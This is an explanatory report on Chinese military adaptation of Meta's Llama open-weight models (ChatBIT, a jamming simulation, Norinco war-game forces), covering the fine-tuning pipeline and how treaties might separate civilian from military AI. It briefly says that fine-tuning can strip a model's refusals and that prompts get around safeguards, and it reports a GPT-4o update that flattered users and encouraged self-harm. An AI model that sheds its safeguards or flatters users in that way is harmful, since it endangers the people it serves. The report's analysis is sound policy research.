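# Foreign military use of open-weight AI models: the Llama case and what it means for treaties

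## Open-weight models and the line between civilian and military AI

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numerical values it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The American company Meta's Llama language models are among the best-known examples. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) documents how researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, adapted Llama for defense work, although Meta's license forbade military use. One result was a question-answering model named ChatBIT. In November 2024, the month Cheung's article appeared, Meta opened the same models to US defense agencies.

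Governments that negotiate over military AI usually want to restrict how armed forces use AI without restricting civilian research and commerce. This is hard to do with open-weight models, because a hospital, a software firm and an army can all have the same file, and the developer has no record of what any of them does with it.

### What weights are and what publishing them allows

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. They are random at the start of training. The developer then runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the predictions closer to the real text. Everything the trained model can do depends on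 the final weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, therefore focused on weights in its 2024 report on open models. Anyone who has the weights effectively has the model, because the program that runs it is short by comparison and free versions are easy to find.

The weights are also easy to copy. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) lists four sizes of the first version, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the smallest is about 14 gigabytes and the largest about 130, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive. The main expense is training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending and pays only for storage.

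Changing a model is also easy, though harder than copying it. In fine-tuning, a user trains an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller, specialized set of data to produce a derivative model. NTIA gives the example of a developer who adds text in a language that the original training data left out. The procedure is the same if the added text is a collection of military documents. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and it is very common. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

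Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can also use fine-tuning to undo that training. External filters that screen requests and answers are even weaker once the weights are public, because users can run the model without them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove the safeguards from any model, and that the realistic aim of a technical defense is to make removing them burdensome.

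A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, so nothing the user types has to be sent elsewhere. NTIA notes that this appeals to health care and finance, where confidentiality is a legal duty. It appeals to armed forces for much the same reason. Militaries keep sensitive work on networks that are not connected to the internet, and a downloaded model can run on such a network without its developer learning of it.

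NTIA saw one partial limit here, because the largest models tend to need commercial data centers, and a government or developer can make legal demands of a data center's owner. That limit has weakened since 2024. Meta's newest open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion weights, more than twelve times as many as the largest first-generation Llama, and it runs on two desktop Apple computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two desktops would not serve a whole army at once, but they would serve a research group or a small staff, who could use the model without outsiders knowing.

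### Access through a developer's servers

Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights and sell access to the model. Customers send requests over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests automatically. The developer's servers run the model and return the answer, so every request passes through machines the developer controls. The company can ask customers who they are before opening an account, refuse some of them, keep logs, check the logs for forbidden uses and close offenders' accounts. Casper and colleagues point out that open weights generally rule out this kind of central monitoring.

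Two OpenAI models illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight AI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which now has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown a comparable fault, OpenAI could have released a corrected version and asked people to use it, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working. Hugging Face could remove its own copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined user would look for a copy elsewhere.

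AI models range from closed to open. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API but keep the weights on their own servers. At the other extreme, a few developers publish the weights, training data and training code with no restrictions on use. Llama falls in between, because Meta published the weights but withheld the training code and attached conditions. Specialists therefore call it open-weight rather than "open source", a term that in software normally implies freedom to use the product for any purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that regulators should pay more attention to access to the weights than to the wording of licenses, because a person needs the weights to repurpose a model, and license terms are often hard to enforce. Its example is the reported Chinese military use of Llama.

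An army could still use a closed model, even if it is available only through the developer's servers. Users find prompts that get around a model's refusals, and some have removed safeguards by fine-tuning through an API. A customer can presumably also lie about who is paying. Thieves could steal closed weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Server access does give the developer some chance of noticing military use, and the developer can then close the account.

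How much a military gains from open-weight models depends partly on how good the models are. The same report estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests. A military that relies on downloaded models can therefore use something close to what the leading companies were selling a year earlier.

### Llama's releases

Meta announced the first version of Llama on February 24, 2023, under a noncommercial research license, and granted access case by case to academics, government and civil society organizations and industrial laboratories. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which users pass files directly to one another and no central operator can withdraw them. The leak showed that vetting recipients protects a model's weights only until one recipient passes them on. That June Richard Blumenthal and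 Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They acknowledged that having the full model allows research that closed systems do not, but argued that companies can update and control centralized models more effectively when abuse appears. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering researchers an API.

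When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it stopped vetting users and let most people and companies download the weights, including for commercial use, once they accepted its license. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, versions 3.1 and 3.2 in July and September 2024, and Llama 4 in April 2025. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family, as a closed model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as a clean break with Llama. Meta returned to open weights in August with a small model, Muse Glimmer, while Zuckerberg argued in an essay, reported by Fortune (2026), that America needed open models to counter the Chinese ones. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October but has kept its strongest models, the Muse Wonder line, closed. Muse Spark Open again carries an acceptable use policy, the part of a license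 that lists forbidden uses, as Lambert notes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026).

### How the PLA obtains technology

The PLA draws on its own academies, large state-owned defense companies and, increasingly, civilian firms and universities. Civilian firms and universities are involved partly because of military-civil fusion, a policy that President Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping has made central to his defense program. The policy is meant to move technology from the civilian economy into the armed forces and to let civilian suppliers compete for military contracts.

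McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state companies or defense-affiliated research institutions. Yet among the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. The notices leave out classified purchases, and McFaul and colleagues think that many of the apparently private firms have undeclared state ties. A contract notice also does not establish that a unit uses the product, and a research paper like the one on ChatBIT is even weaker evidence of use.

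A treaty cannot separate civilian from military AI by who makes it, because the suppliers are mixed. Many of these firms advertise products for both civilian and military customers.

### Where a treaty could draw the line

A use-based boundary sorts AI systems as civilian or military by what people use them for. In September 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei, a former deputy director of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, called for the United Nations to restrict the application of AI in warfare. Such a rule would allow a language model to be used to summarize medical papers but restrict the same model once officers used it to help select targets. Cheung contrasts He's appeal with the work of the academy's own researchers, who built ChatBIT, and doubts that Beijing is interested in restraint. That inference is a little hasty, because a government can want a limit that binds every country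 and still keep building until one exists. But the contrast does show that a use-based rule requires some way for other countries to find out what an academy does with a model after downloading it.

A development-based boundary applies duties when a developer trains or releases a model, whatever anyone does with it later. The European Union's AI Act contains one, and treaty negotiators could borrow the technique, although the Act is the law of only one bloc. Under the Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. Luong gives figures of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, so both are over the threshold, whoever uses them. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. Constantin (2026), in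 *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observes that open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other requirements, but that the exemption does not cover the most advanced models. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also steers developers toward safeguards before release, because monitoring an open-weight model afterwards is so difficult.

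A development-based boundary burdens every developer of a large model, including the many whose work no army will ever use. It also comes too late for models already in circulation. NTIA made this point about restrictions on publishing weights, which do the most good for unreleased models.

A military exemption excludes military or national security systems from an agreement's scope. Article 2 of the AI Act also contains one, for AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells target-recognition software to a European army has no obligations under the Act for that system. If someone later uses the software for civilian purposes, the Act applies to it. The exemption therefore depends on how a system is used, and it is in the same statute as the duties on developers. A company could have to complete a full risk assessment for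 a base model even though the army that fine-tunes it would not have to complete one for the derivative.

Inspectors could often tell older military technology from related civilian products by looking at it, or could at least trace the goods to the buyer. They can do neither with open model weights. A hospital's server and an isolated military network can hold identical copies of the same file, and if someone modifies one copy, inspectors cannot see the change. It is therefore unclear how a line between civilian and military AI can be based on use when the same published file serves both.

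## How downloaded weights become a military system

A downloaded Llama model can summarize a news story, but its training included little military jargon and none of an army's internal documents. To build a military system, a team chooses a base model, collects military text and fine-tunes the model on it. Sometimes the team adjusts the model further with examples of good and bad answers. The team then compresses the model, connects it to internal documents and installs it on an isolated network. Civilian firms do much the same when they build an assistant for lawyers or nurses.

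The most detailed public accounts are American. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes TRACLM, a series of three models that a US Army research center made, one of them from Llama 2. It appeared a month before Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company EdgeRunner AI built for military users. For the Chinese side, Haver (2025) collected PLA articles, patents and purchasing records in *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security company Recorded Future. Haver did not check the technical claims in these sources and warns that developers have reason to exaggerate.

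### Choosing a base model

The team first chooses a model that suits its task and fits its hardware, then downloads the weights to its own machines. Larger models usually give better answers but need more memory. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-weight version of the first Llama beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most tests and ran on a single graphics chip. A small team could therefore use it. Ruiz and Sell started with a 3-billion-weight model, which they picked partly for its permissive license, then moved to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and finally to a model of similar size from the French company Mistral.

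Early Llama was trained mostly on English text, an obvious weakness for a Chinese team. Its vocabulary was also poorly suited to Chinese. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) reports that the first Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and that the model needed three or four tokens for each of the others.

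Cui and colleagues added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to Llama's vocabulary, which cut one 28-character sentence from 35 tokens to 16. They also trained the model further on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, and an improved version on 120 gigabytes. The new vocabulary mainly makes the model faster. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) found that adding Chinese vocabulary reduced the number of tokens Llama 2 needed for Chinese text by 44 percent but did not improve test results, and made them worse for Mixtral, a larger Mistral model. The gains in Chinese therefore probably came from the extra training text. A team that starts from a Chinese base model today can skip both steps.

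### Assembling military text

Developers start with documents and usually turn them into a large set of questions with answers. Ruiz and Sell used simple scripts to download more than 4,300 unclassified publications from an Army website, totaling over 80 million tokens. They trained the first version of their model on almost unprocessed text. For the second, they removed tables of contents and similar material, and added 52,000 general questions and answers so that the model would respond to requests instead of merely continuing a text. The second version still struggled with follow-up questions. Ruiz and Sell suspected that it needed more examples, particularly about the Army.

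For the third version they turned the manuals into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs. A program cut the manuals into chunks and prompted Mixtral to write questions and answers about each chunk and then grade them, making up to ten attempts per chunk. Training one model on another's output is a form of distillation. FitzGerald and colleagues produced 1.6 million records with a similar process, in which one model summarized each document, another wrote the questions and answers, and a third accepted, repaired or rejected them. This method is cheap, but if the writing and grading models make the same mistake, it goes into the training data.

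The US Army publishes much of its doctrine, so its researchers had plenty of text to train on. But in a 2023 article cited by Haver, staff of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences complained that there was too little text on defense science and technology intelligence to train a model, and that state secrets and sensitive intelligence were difficult to use. One reason is that a model can reproduce passages of its training text, so an army that trains a model on secret documents has to keep the model secret too.

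It is unclear how far the PLA has overcome this. Cheung lists classified documents among the sources of Chinese training data, but cites a paper about policing for that point. Haver describes an October 2024 patent application from a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer. The application proposes training a model on reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and other intelligence, with military specialists checking part of the data. It does not establish that the institute ever had such a collection.

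### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The team next runs a training program that fine-tunes the base model on the questions and answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the program has to store a correction along with each weight, and usually two running averages of past corrections. Even at two bytes per number, a 13-billion-weight model needs 104 gigabytes, and Nvidia's A100, the chip Meta used to train the first Llama, holds 80.

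LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

- W is one of the model's original weight matrices, a grid of numbers with d rows and k columns.
- W' is the adapted matrix that the finished model uses.
- A and B are the small matrices that the team trains. A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W.
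- r is the rank, a small number that the team chooses. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction but means more values to train.
- α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Dividing it by r means that the team does not have to retune the training each time it tries a different rank.

At the start, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training gradually builds up the correction. The team can then add the correction to W, which leaves the model's size and speed unchanged. Or it can keep A and B in a separate file, called an adapter, and swap adapters for different tasks. Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4 on GPT-3 and reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In their tests, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better.

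Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) later found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets, but learns less efficiently when the data contain more than the adapter can hold. It also found that LoRA does worse when a team adapts only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues did. These matrices are the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. Cheung reports that LoRA has become a crucial method for Chinese researchers adapting Llama. Both American teams had enough hardware to train all the weights.

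Fine-tuning can go wrong even with good data. FitzGerald and colleagues made more than 40 full training runs. In one, they adjusted the weights in steps ten times as large as those used for the final model, and some other settings also differed. The resulting model made about six times as many errors as the final one on questions about infantry and other combat arms. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

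Special Army training improves on a general model, but the advantage may not last. Ruiz and Sell tested their third version on 577 questions from Army officer courses and the US Military Academy. It scored 70 percent, while a general Mistral chat model of the same size scored 61 percent. Meta's Llama 3, which is slightly larger and had no special Army training, scored 73 percent. Llama 3's lead is about 17 questions and could be chance, and the Army's model did better on three of four other military tests. Still, an army that waits for the next free release may get much of the improvement without doing its own training.

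FitzGerald and colleagues claim that EdgeRunner's fine-tuned, laptop-sized model matches OpenAI's GPT-5 on military tasks. Across four tests at three settings each, EdgeRunner's model won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. But a tie only means that the test could not distinguish the models. On the 142-question cybersecurity test, EdgeRunner's model made 39 percent more errors at the medium setting, and this counted as a tie. The company also wrote the tests and keeps them private, so the claim is best read as a vendor's evidence that a small model can do well on questions about doctrine.

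### What one training run costs

An example with round numbers gives a sense of scale. The model has 13 billion weights in 40 layers, each 5,120 numbers wide. Those are the dimensions of the first Llama at that size, and *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) gives the same layers and width for Llama 2. The rest are assumptions:

- The team trains rank-8 adapters on two square matrices in each layer.
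- It has 100,000 dialogues of 500 tokens each and goes through them once.
- Training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.
- The team uses one A100 chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values to train | 40 × 2 × 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) | 6.6 million, or 0.05% of the model |
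| Size at 16 bits per weight | 13 billion × 2 bytes | 26 GB |
| Size at 4 bits per weight | 13 billion × 0.5 bytes | 6.5 GB |
| Training text | 100,000 × 500 | 50 million tokens |
| Operations for fine-tuning | 6 × 13 billion × 50 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations for pretraining on a trillion tokens | 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² |
| Time to fine-tune on one A100 | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.4 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) | about 9 hours |

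Fine-tuning therefore takes about a 20,000th of the computation of pretraining, the original training on general text, and less than half a day on one chip. Meta's own records lead to a similar estimate, since Touvron and colleagues report 135,168 chip-hours for the 13-billion-weight model, and a 20,000th of that is just under 7 hours. The estimate is somewhat high for LoRA, because LoRA does not compute corrections for the frozen weights. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, which would shorten the run to about 6 hours. Either way, the run uses less than a two-millionth of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

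A whole project takes more computing time than a single training run. The third TRACLM model took 26 hours on four A100s, or close to 72 hours including the time to generate the questions and answers. Teaching an early Llama model Chinese would be a larger job than the military training. Cui and colleagues used 20 gigabytes of text, by a rough count nearly four billion tokens, which the single chip in the example would take about a month to process. A university department could still afford that. A military team would probably find expert time and usable documents harder to get than computing power.

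### Adjusting the model with preference data

A fine-tuned model may have the right facts and still give rambling or badly judged answers. To correct this, a team can collect pairs of answers to the same question and have people mark which one they prefer. The older method uses these preferences to train a separate model that scores answers, then trains the language model by trial and error to get high scores. This works but is complicated and often unstable.

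Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the pairs directly. The team keeps a frozen copy of the model for comparison. For each answer, let s be the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives the answer divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. An answer that has become more likely since the start of training has a positive s. The training program then minimizes

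loss = −log σ(β(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ belongs to the preferred answer and s₂ to the rejected one. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most effect on the weights.

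Cheung reports that Chinese researchers have used this method on Llama. Cheung describes it as a kind of reinforcement learning, but Rafailov and colleagues designed it to avoid that kind of trial-and-error training. The step is optional, and neither American team describes doing it for its own model. The method's weakness is that people can only mark what they notice. If officers prefer a confident answer with a false detail to a hesitant correct one, the model becomes more likely to give confident false answers.

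### Compressing the model

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding its weights. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, and a scale factor for each small block of weights converts these back to roughly the original numbers. The model in the example shrinks from 26 gigabytes to 6.5, plus a little for the scale factors, and can then fit on an ordinary laptop. The rounding introduces small errors, so a careful team tests the compressed model again. FitzGerald and colleagues trained their model at 16 bits, compressed most of it to 4 bits, and reported test results for the compressed version.

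They also measured the speed of their base model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on different machines. It produced 262 tokens per second on a high-end gaming graphics card, 95 on a MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air. Answers in their military tests averaged 2,625 tokens, including the model's written reasoning. A soldier would wait 10 seconds for an average answer with the graphics card, about half a minute with the MacBook Pro and nearly two minutes with the MacBook Air. Those waits are acceptable for looking up a maintenance procedure but too long for many uses in combat. A 13-billion-weight Llama might well be slower on the same laptop, because gpt-oss-20b uses only some of its weights for each token.

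PLA researchers are interested in small models for the same reason. Cheung notes that they prioritize "lightweight" models for front-line use and cites a paper on Aiwu, a system that can reportedly run on both crewed and uncrewed platforms.

### Connecting the model to internal documents

Fine-tuning is a poor way to keep a model up to date, because each change in the facts requires more training. Most teams therefore add a search system, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. A program divides the army's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and puts them into the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages. EdgeRunner's software also links to the passages so that the user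 can check the answer.

Keeping the documents outside the weights also eases the problem of secret data, because an army can replace or delete them and restrict who may search them. The Norinco patent proposes a separate, searchable store of intelligence that operators update in real time. An August 2024 article in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, compares large models to encyclopedias that contain only their training data, and argues that the models depend on current intelligence to judge a battlefield.

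Retrieval reduces invented facts but does not eliminate them. The search may return the wrong passage, or the model may add something that the passage does not contain. These inventions can look plausible. Ruiz and Sell asked a general model about supplying an armored brigade with Class III and Class V items, which in the US Army mean fuel and ammunition. The model described them as consumables and repair parts, and gave confident advice. TRACLM got both right. A logistics officer would catch the mistake, but a newcomer might not. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT also wrote that current language models invent too much for direct use in open-source intelligence.

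### Running on an isolated network

In the last step, the team copies the weights, the software that runs them and the document store onto machines with no internet connection. Besides secrecy, FitzGerald and colleagues give two reasons for working offline: an enemy can destroy a data center or the network that leads to it, and a hosted model costs more. They estimate that GPT-5 would cost $249 a year for each user who only asks questions and $6,273 for each user who assigns it longer tasks. A local model has no such fees once the army has the hardware, though EdgeRunner sells local models and so has an interest in the comparison.

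In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Ruiz and Sell's US Army research center used T0, an open model with 3 billion weights, on classified networks to summarize and sort documents from a large Army experiment. T0 had trouble with Army jargon, but the analysts could not replace it with a commercial service, partly because the networks were classified. That experience led to TRACLM. The T0 work is better evidence of military use than a patent or test scores, although the analysts were studying an experiment rather than combat.

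Isolation creates problems for the army too. The model cannot search the web, and someone has to carry in every new version and document. An army that wants thousands of people to use a large model at once also has to build a data center inside the secure network.

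## What Chinese military researchers built on Llama

Chinese military researchers have described several experiments with Llama in journal articles, conference papers and patent applications, most of them from 2024. The best-known experiment produced ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence analysts. Other researchers used Llama 2 to help train a simulated radar jammer. Some proposed using it to direct units in war-game software or to plan the processing of satellite images.

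### ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented ChatBIT in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, a seven-page article in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university. Two of the six authors work for the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences: Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center, and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Three others, including the lead author, are at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials presumably gave the model its name. The sixth is at Minzu University, also in Beijing. The city's natural science foundation funded the work. Most of the team works at civilian universities, though Cheung describes them simply as researchers from the academy.

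The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which analysts compile from public material such as news reports and websites. The term has nothing to do with open-source software. They collected about 100,000 military dialogues from the internet and fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight Llama on them. Cheung cites their article in a passage about LoRA, so the researchers probably used that method. If the dialogues averaged 500 tokens, the training could have taken about nine hours on one A100 chip. Because the data came from the internet, ChatBIT is not evidence that the PLA has trained Llama on secret documents.

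Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the amount of data "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most such models learn from (Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Reuters, November 2024). That comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done the general training and the Chinese team only had to add military material. But the data set was also small for a military fine-tuning project. The US Army's TRACLM learned from about five times as many examples, and EdgeRunner's model from 16 times as many.

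Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built on Llama by LMSYS, a group of university researchers. ChatBIT scored higher on four automatic measures, by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information on military subjects.

Cheung describes two of the article's sample questions. When the researchers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. On two metrics for evaluating weapons systems, ChatBIT gave a detailed explanation and Vicuna a superficial one. These examples make the claimed improvement plausible, but the researchers chose them, and two questions are too few to show how often the model is right.

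### What the ChatBIT scores measure

BLEU and ROUGE score a model's answer by counting the words it shares with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote. Researchers devised BLEU to test machine translation and ROUGE to test summaries. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. Some versions of ROUGE also account for the answer's length.

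BLEU starts from the answer and measures how much of it appears in the reference. Its usual form is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

- p₁ is the share of the answer's single words that appear in the reference.
- p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words.
- b is 1 for most answers, and less than 1 for answers that are shorter than the reference.

Researchers usually multiply all these scores by 100. An invented example shows the difficulty with them. The reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometers", and two models reply as follows:

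| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The missile has a range of 900 kilometers" (false) | 71 | 88 | 71 | 88 |
| "It can hit targets 300 km away" (true) | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The false answer scores much higher because it repeats the reference's wording, but the one word it gets wrong is the only one that matters to an analyst. Over thousands of questions, a more accurate model's answers will probably share more words with the references, but a lead of two or three points out of 100 could have other explanations.

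Style may explain part of ChatBIT's score. Fine-tuning teaches a model to phrase its answers like those in its training data. If the researchers took their test questions from the same collection of dialogues as the training data, ChatBIT would have gained points just by matching the style of the reference answers. Language may explain part of it too. Early Llama was weak in Chinese, and training on 100,000 Chinese dialogues would have improved ChatBIT's Chinese whatever their subject. A Chinese chatbot of similar size would have been a tougher comparison than Vicuna.

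*A Survey of Automatic Evaluation on the Quality of Generated Text* (Lan, Ma and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, calls human judgment the gold standard and treats automatic scores as a cheaper way to approximate it. In a more informative test of ChatBIT, intelligence analysts would have checked the answers for errors without knowing which model wrote them.

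Some intelligence tasks allow stricter automatic scoring. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, a later Chinese study, uses a language model to pick out the names of weapons, places and organizations in military text. The paper reports that for weapons and equipment, 90 percent of the names the model picked out were correct (precision), and the model found 65 percent of the real names (recall). Recall, unlike a BLEU score, shows an intelligence officer that the model misses about a third of these names, so someone still has to read the documents.

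Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, so the claim that ChatBIT itself reached 90 percent is a misreading. Cheung applies the figure to Vicuna, but Vicuna was compared with ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model than GPT-4. When LMSYS announced Vicuna in March 2023, it used GPT-4 as the judge, and the grades put Vicuna at about 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. ChatBIT's small lead over Vicuna in word overlap does not show how close it came to GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

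### Which Llama the team used

Sources disagree about whether ChatBIT was built on the first 13-billion-weight Llama, from February 2023, or the Llama 2 model of the same size, from July 2023. The evidence favors the first. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call the base model "LLaMA-13B", with the capitalization that Meta dropped for Llama 2. This is a weak clue by itself, because many researchers kept the old spelling for later versions.

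The accounts that name Llama 2 also contain details that fit only the first version of Llama. Cheung writes that the model belongs to Llama 2, but says it was trained on one trillion tokens and cites Meta's February 2023 paper. Meta trained the 13-billion-weight model in the first version on one trillion tokens and Llama 2 on two trillion. Pomfret and Pang also name Llama 2, but date its release to February 2023, five months too early.

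The Reuters story also circulated in several wordings. The Japan Times (2024) printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B", in a sentence that breaks off where the release date should be. The "2" does not appear in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* or Mezha's *China has created an AI model for military use* (2024), which both summarize Reuters. Reuters probably changed the sentence after publishing it, but the copies do not show which wording came first. Haver, who cites the Chinese article as well as Reuters, writes "Llama 13B".

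Meta vetted the recipients of the first Llama but not those of Llama 2. If ChatBIT was built on the first version, its team, which included PLA members, may well have used a leaked copy. The base model would also have been 16 months old when the article appeared in June 2024, two months after Meta released Llama 3.

### A radar-jamming simulation

The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) is a state-owned company and one of the country's largest defense manufacturers. Cheung describes an October 2024 article in which AVIC researchers used Llama 2 to work on self-defense jamming, where an aircraft transmits signals to confuse a radar tracking it. Cheung lists four authors, led by Peng Haojie. Pomfret and Pang mention two AVIC researchers in what appears to be the same study, and quote its purpose as "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies".

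The researchers divided the work between two programs. Llama 2 chose the general settings for jamming the enemy's radar, and a second program made quick adjustments as the enemy maneuvered. The second program was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in a simulation that scored its actions. This division makes sense because a language model can take seconds to answer, and a jammer has to react much faster.

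In one simulation, adding Llama 2 raised the reward by about 25 to 31 percent. The reward is a score, and researchers decide what earns points, so this does not mean that the aircraft escaped 25 to 31 percent more often. For example, if they award 10 points each time the jammer breaks a radar's track and subtract 1 point for each useless transmission, a run with five successes and ten useless transmissions earns 40 points. A run with five successes and no useless transmissions earns 50, which is 25 percent more, although the jammer has defeated no additional radars. Cheung reports that the AVIC jammer improved in both respects, but the percentage does not show how much each improvement contributed.

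The AVIC result also depends on how closely the simulated radar resembles a real one. *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable simulation in which drones jam each other's signals and a language model plans the opponent's flight path. This opponent often earned higher rewards than opponents that flew fixed routes, which are easy to beat. Yang and colleagues present it as a way to make simulator tests harder, and limit their findings to the simulator. The AVIC result should also be limited to simulation. It gives engineers a reason to continue the research, but it is a long way from a jammer that works on an aircraft.

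### Norinco's simulated forces

Researchers at an institute of Norinco, the state-owned arms manufacturer, proposed using Llama 2 in military training software. Li Guangyun and two co-authors presented the idea at a systems engineering conference in August 2024. The proposal concerns computer-generated forces, which are simulated units controlled by software rather than by people. If these units follow fixed scripts, trainees can learn to predict them. The researchers want a language model to assess the situation and choose objectives for the units, and to write varied scripts so that the units respond to terrain, threats and enemy movements.

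Cheung reproduces a diagram from the paper showing a training loop for Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model needs at least two A100 chips unless the team compresses the weights. That equipment could easily fit in a training center but not in a vehicle at the front.

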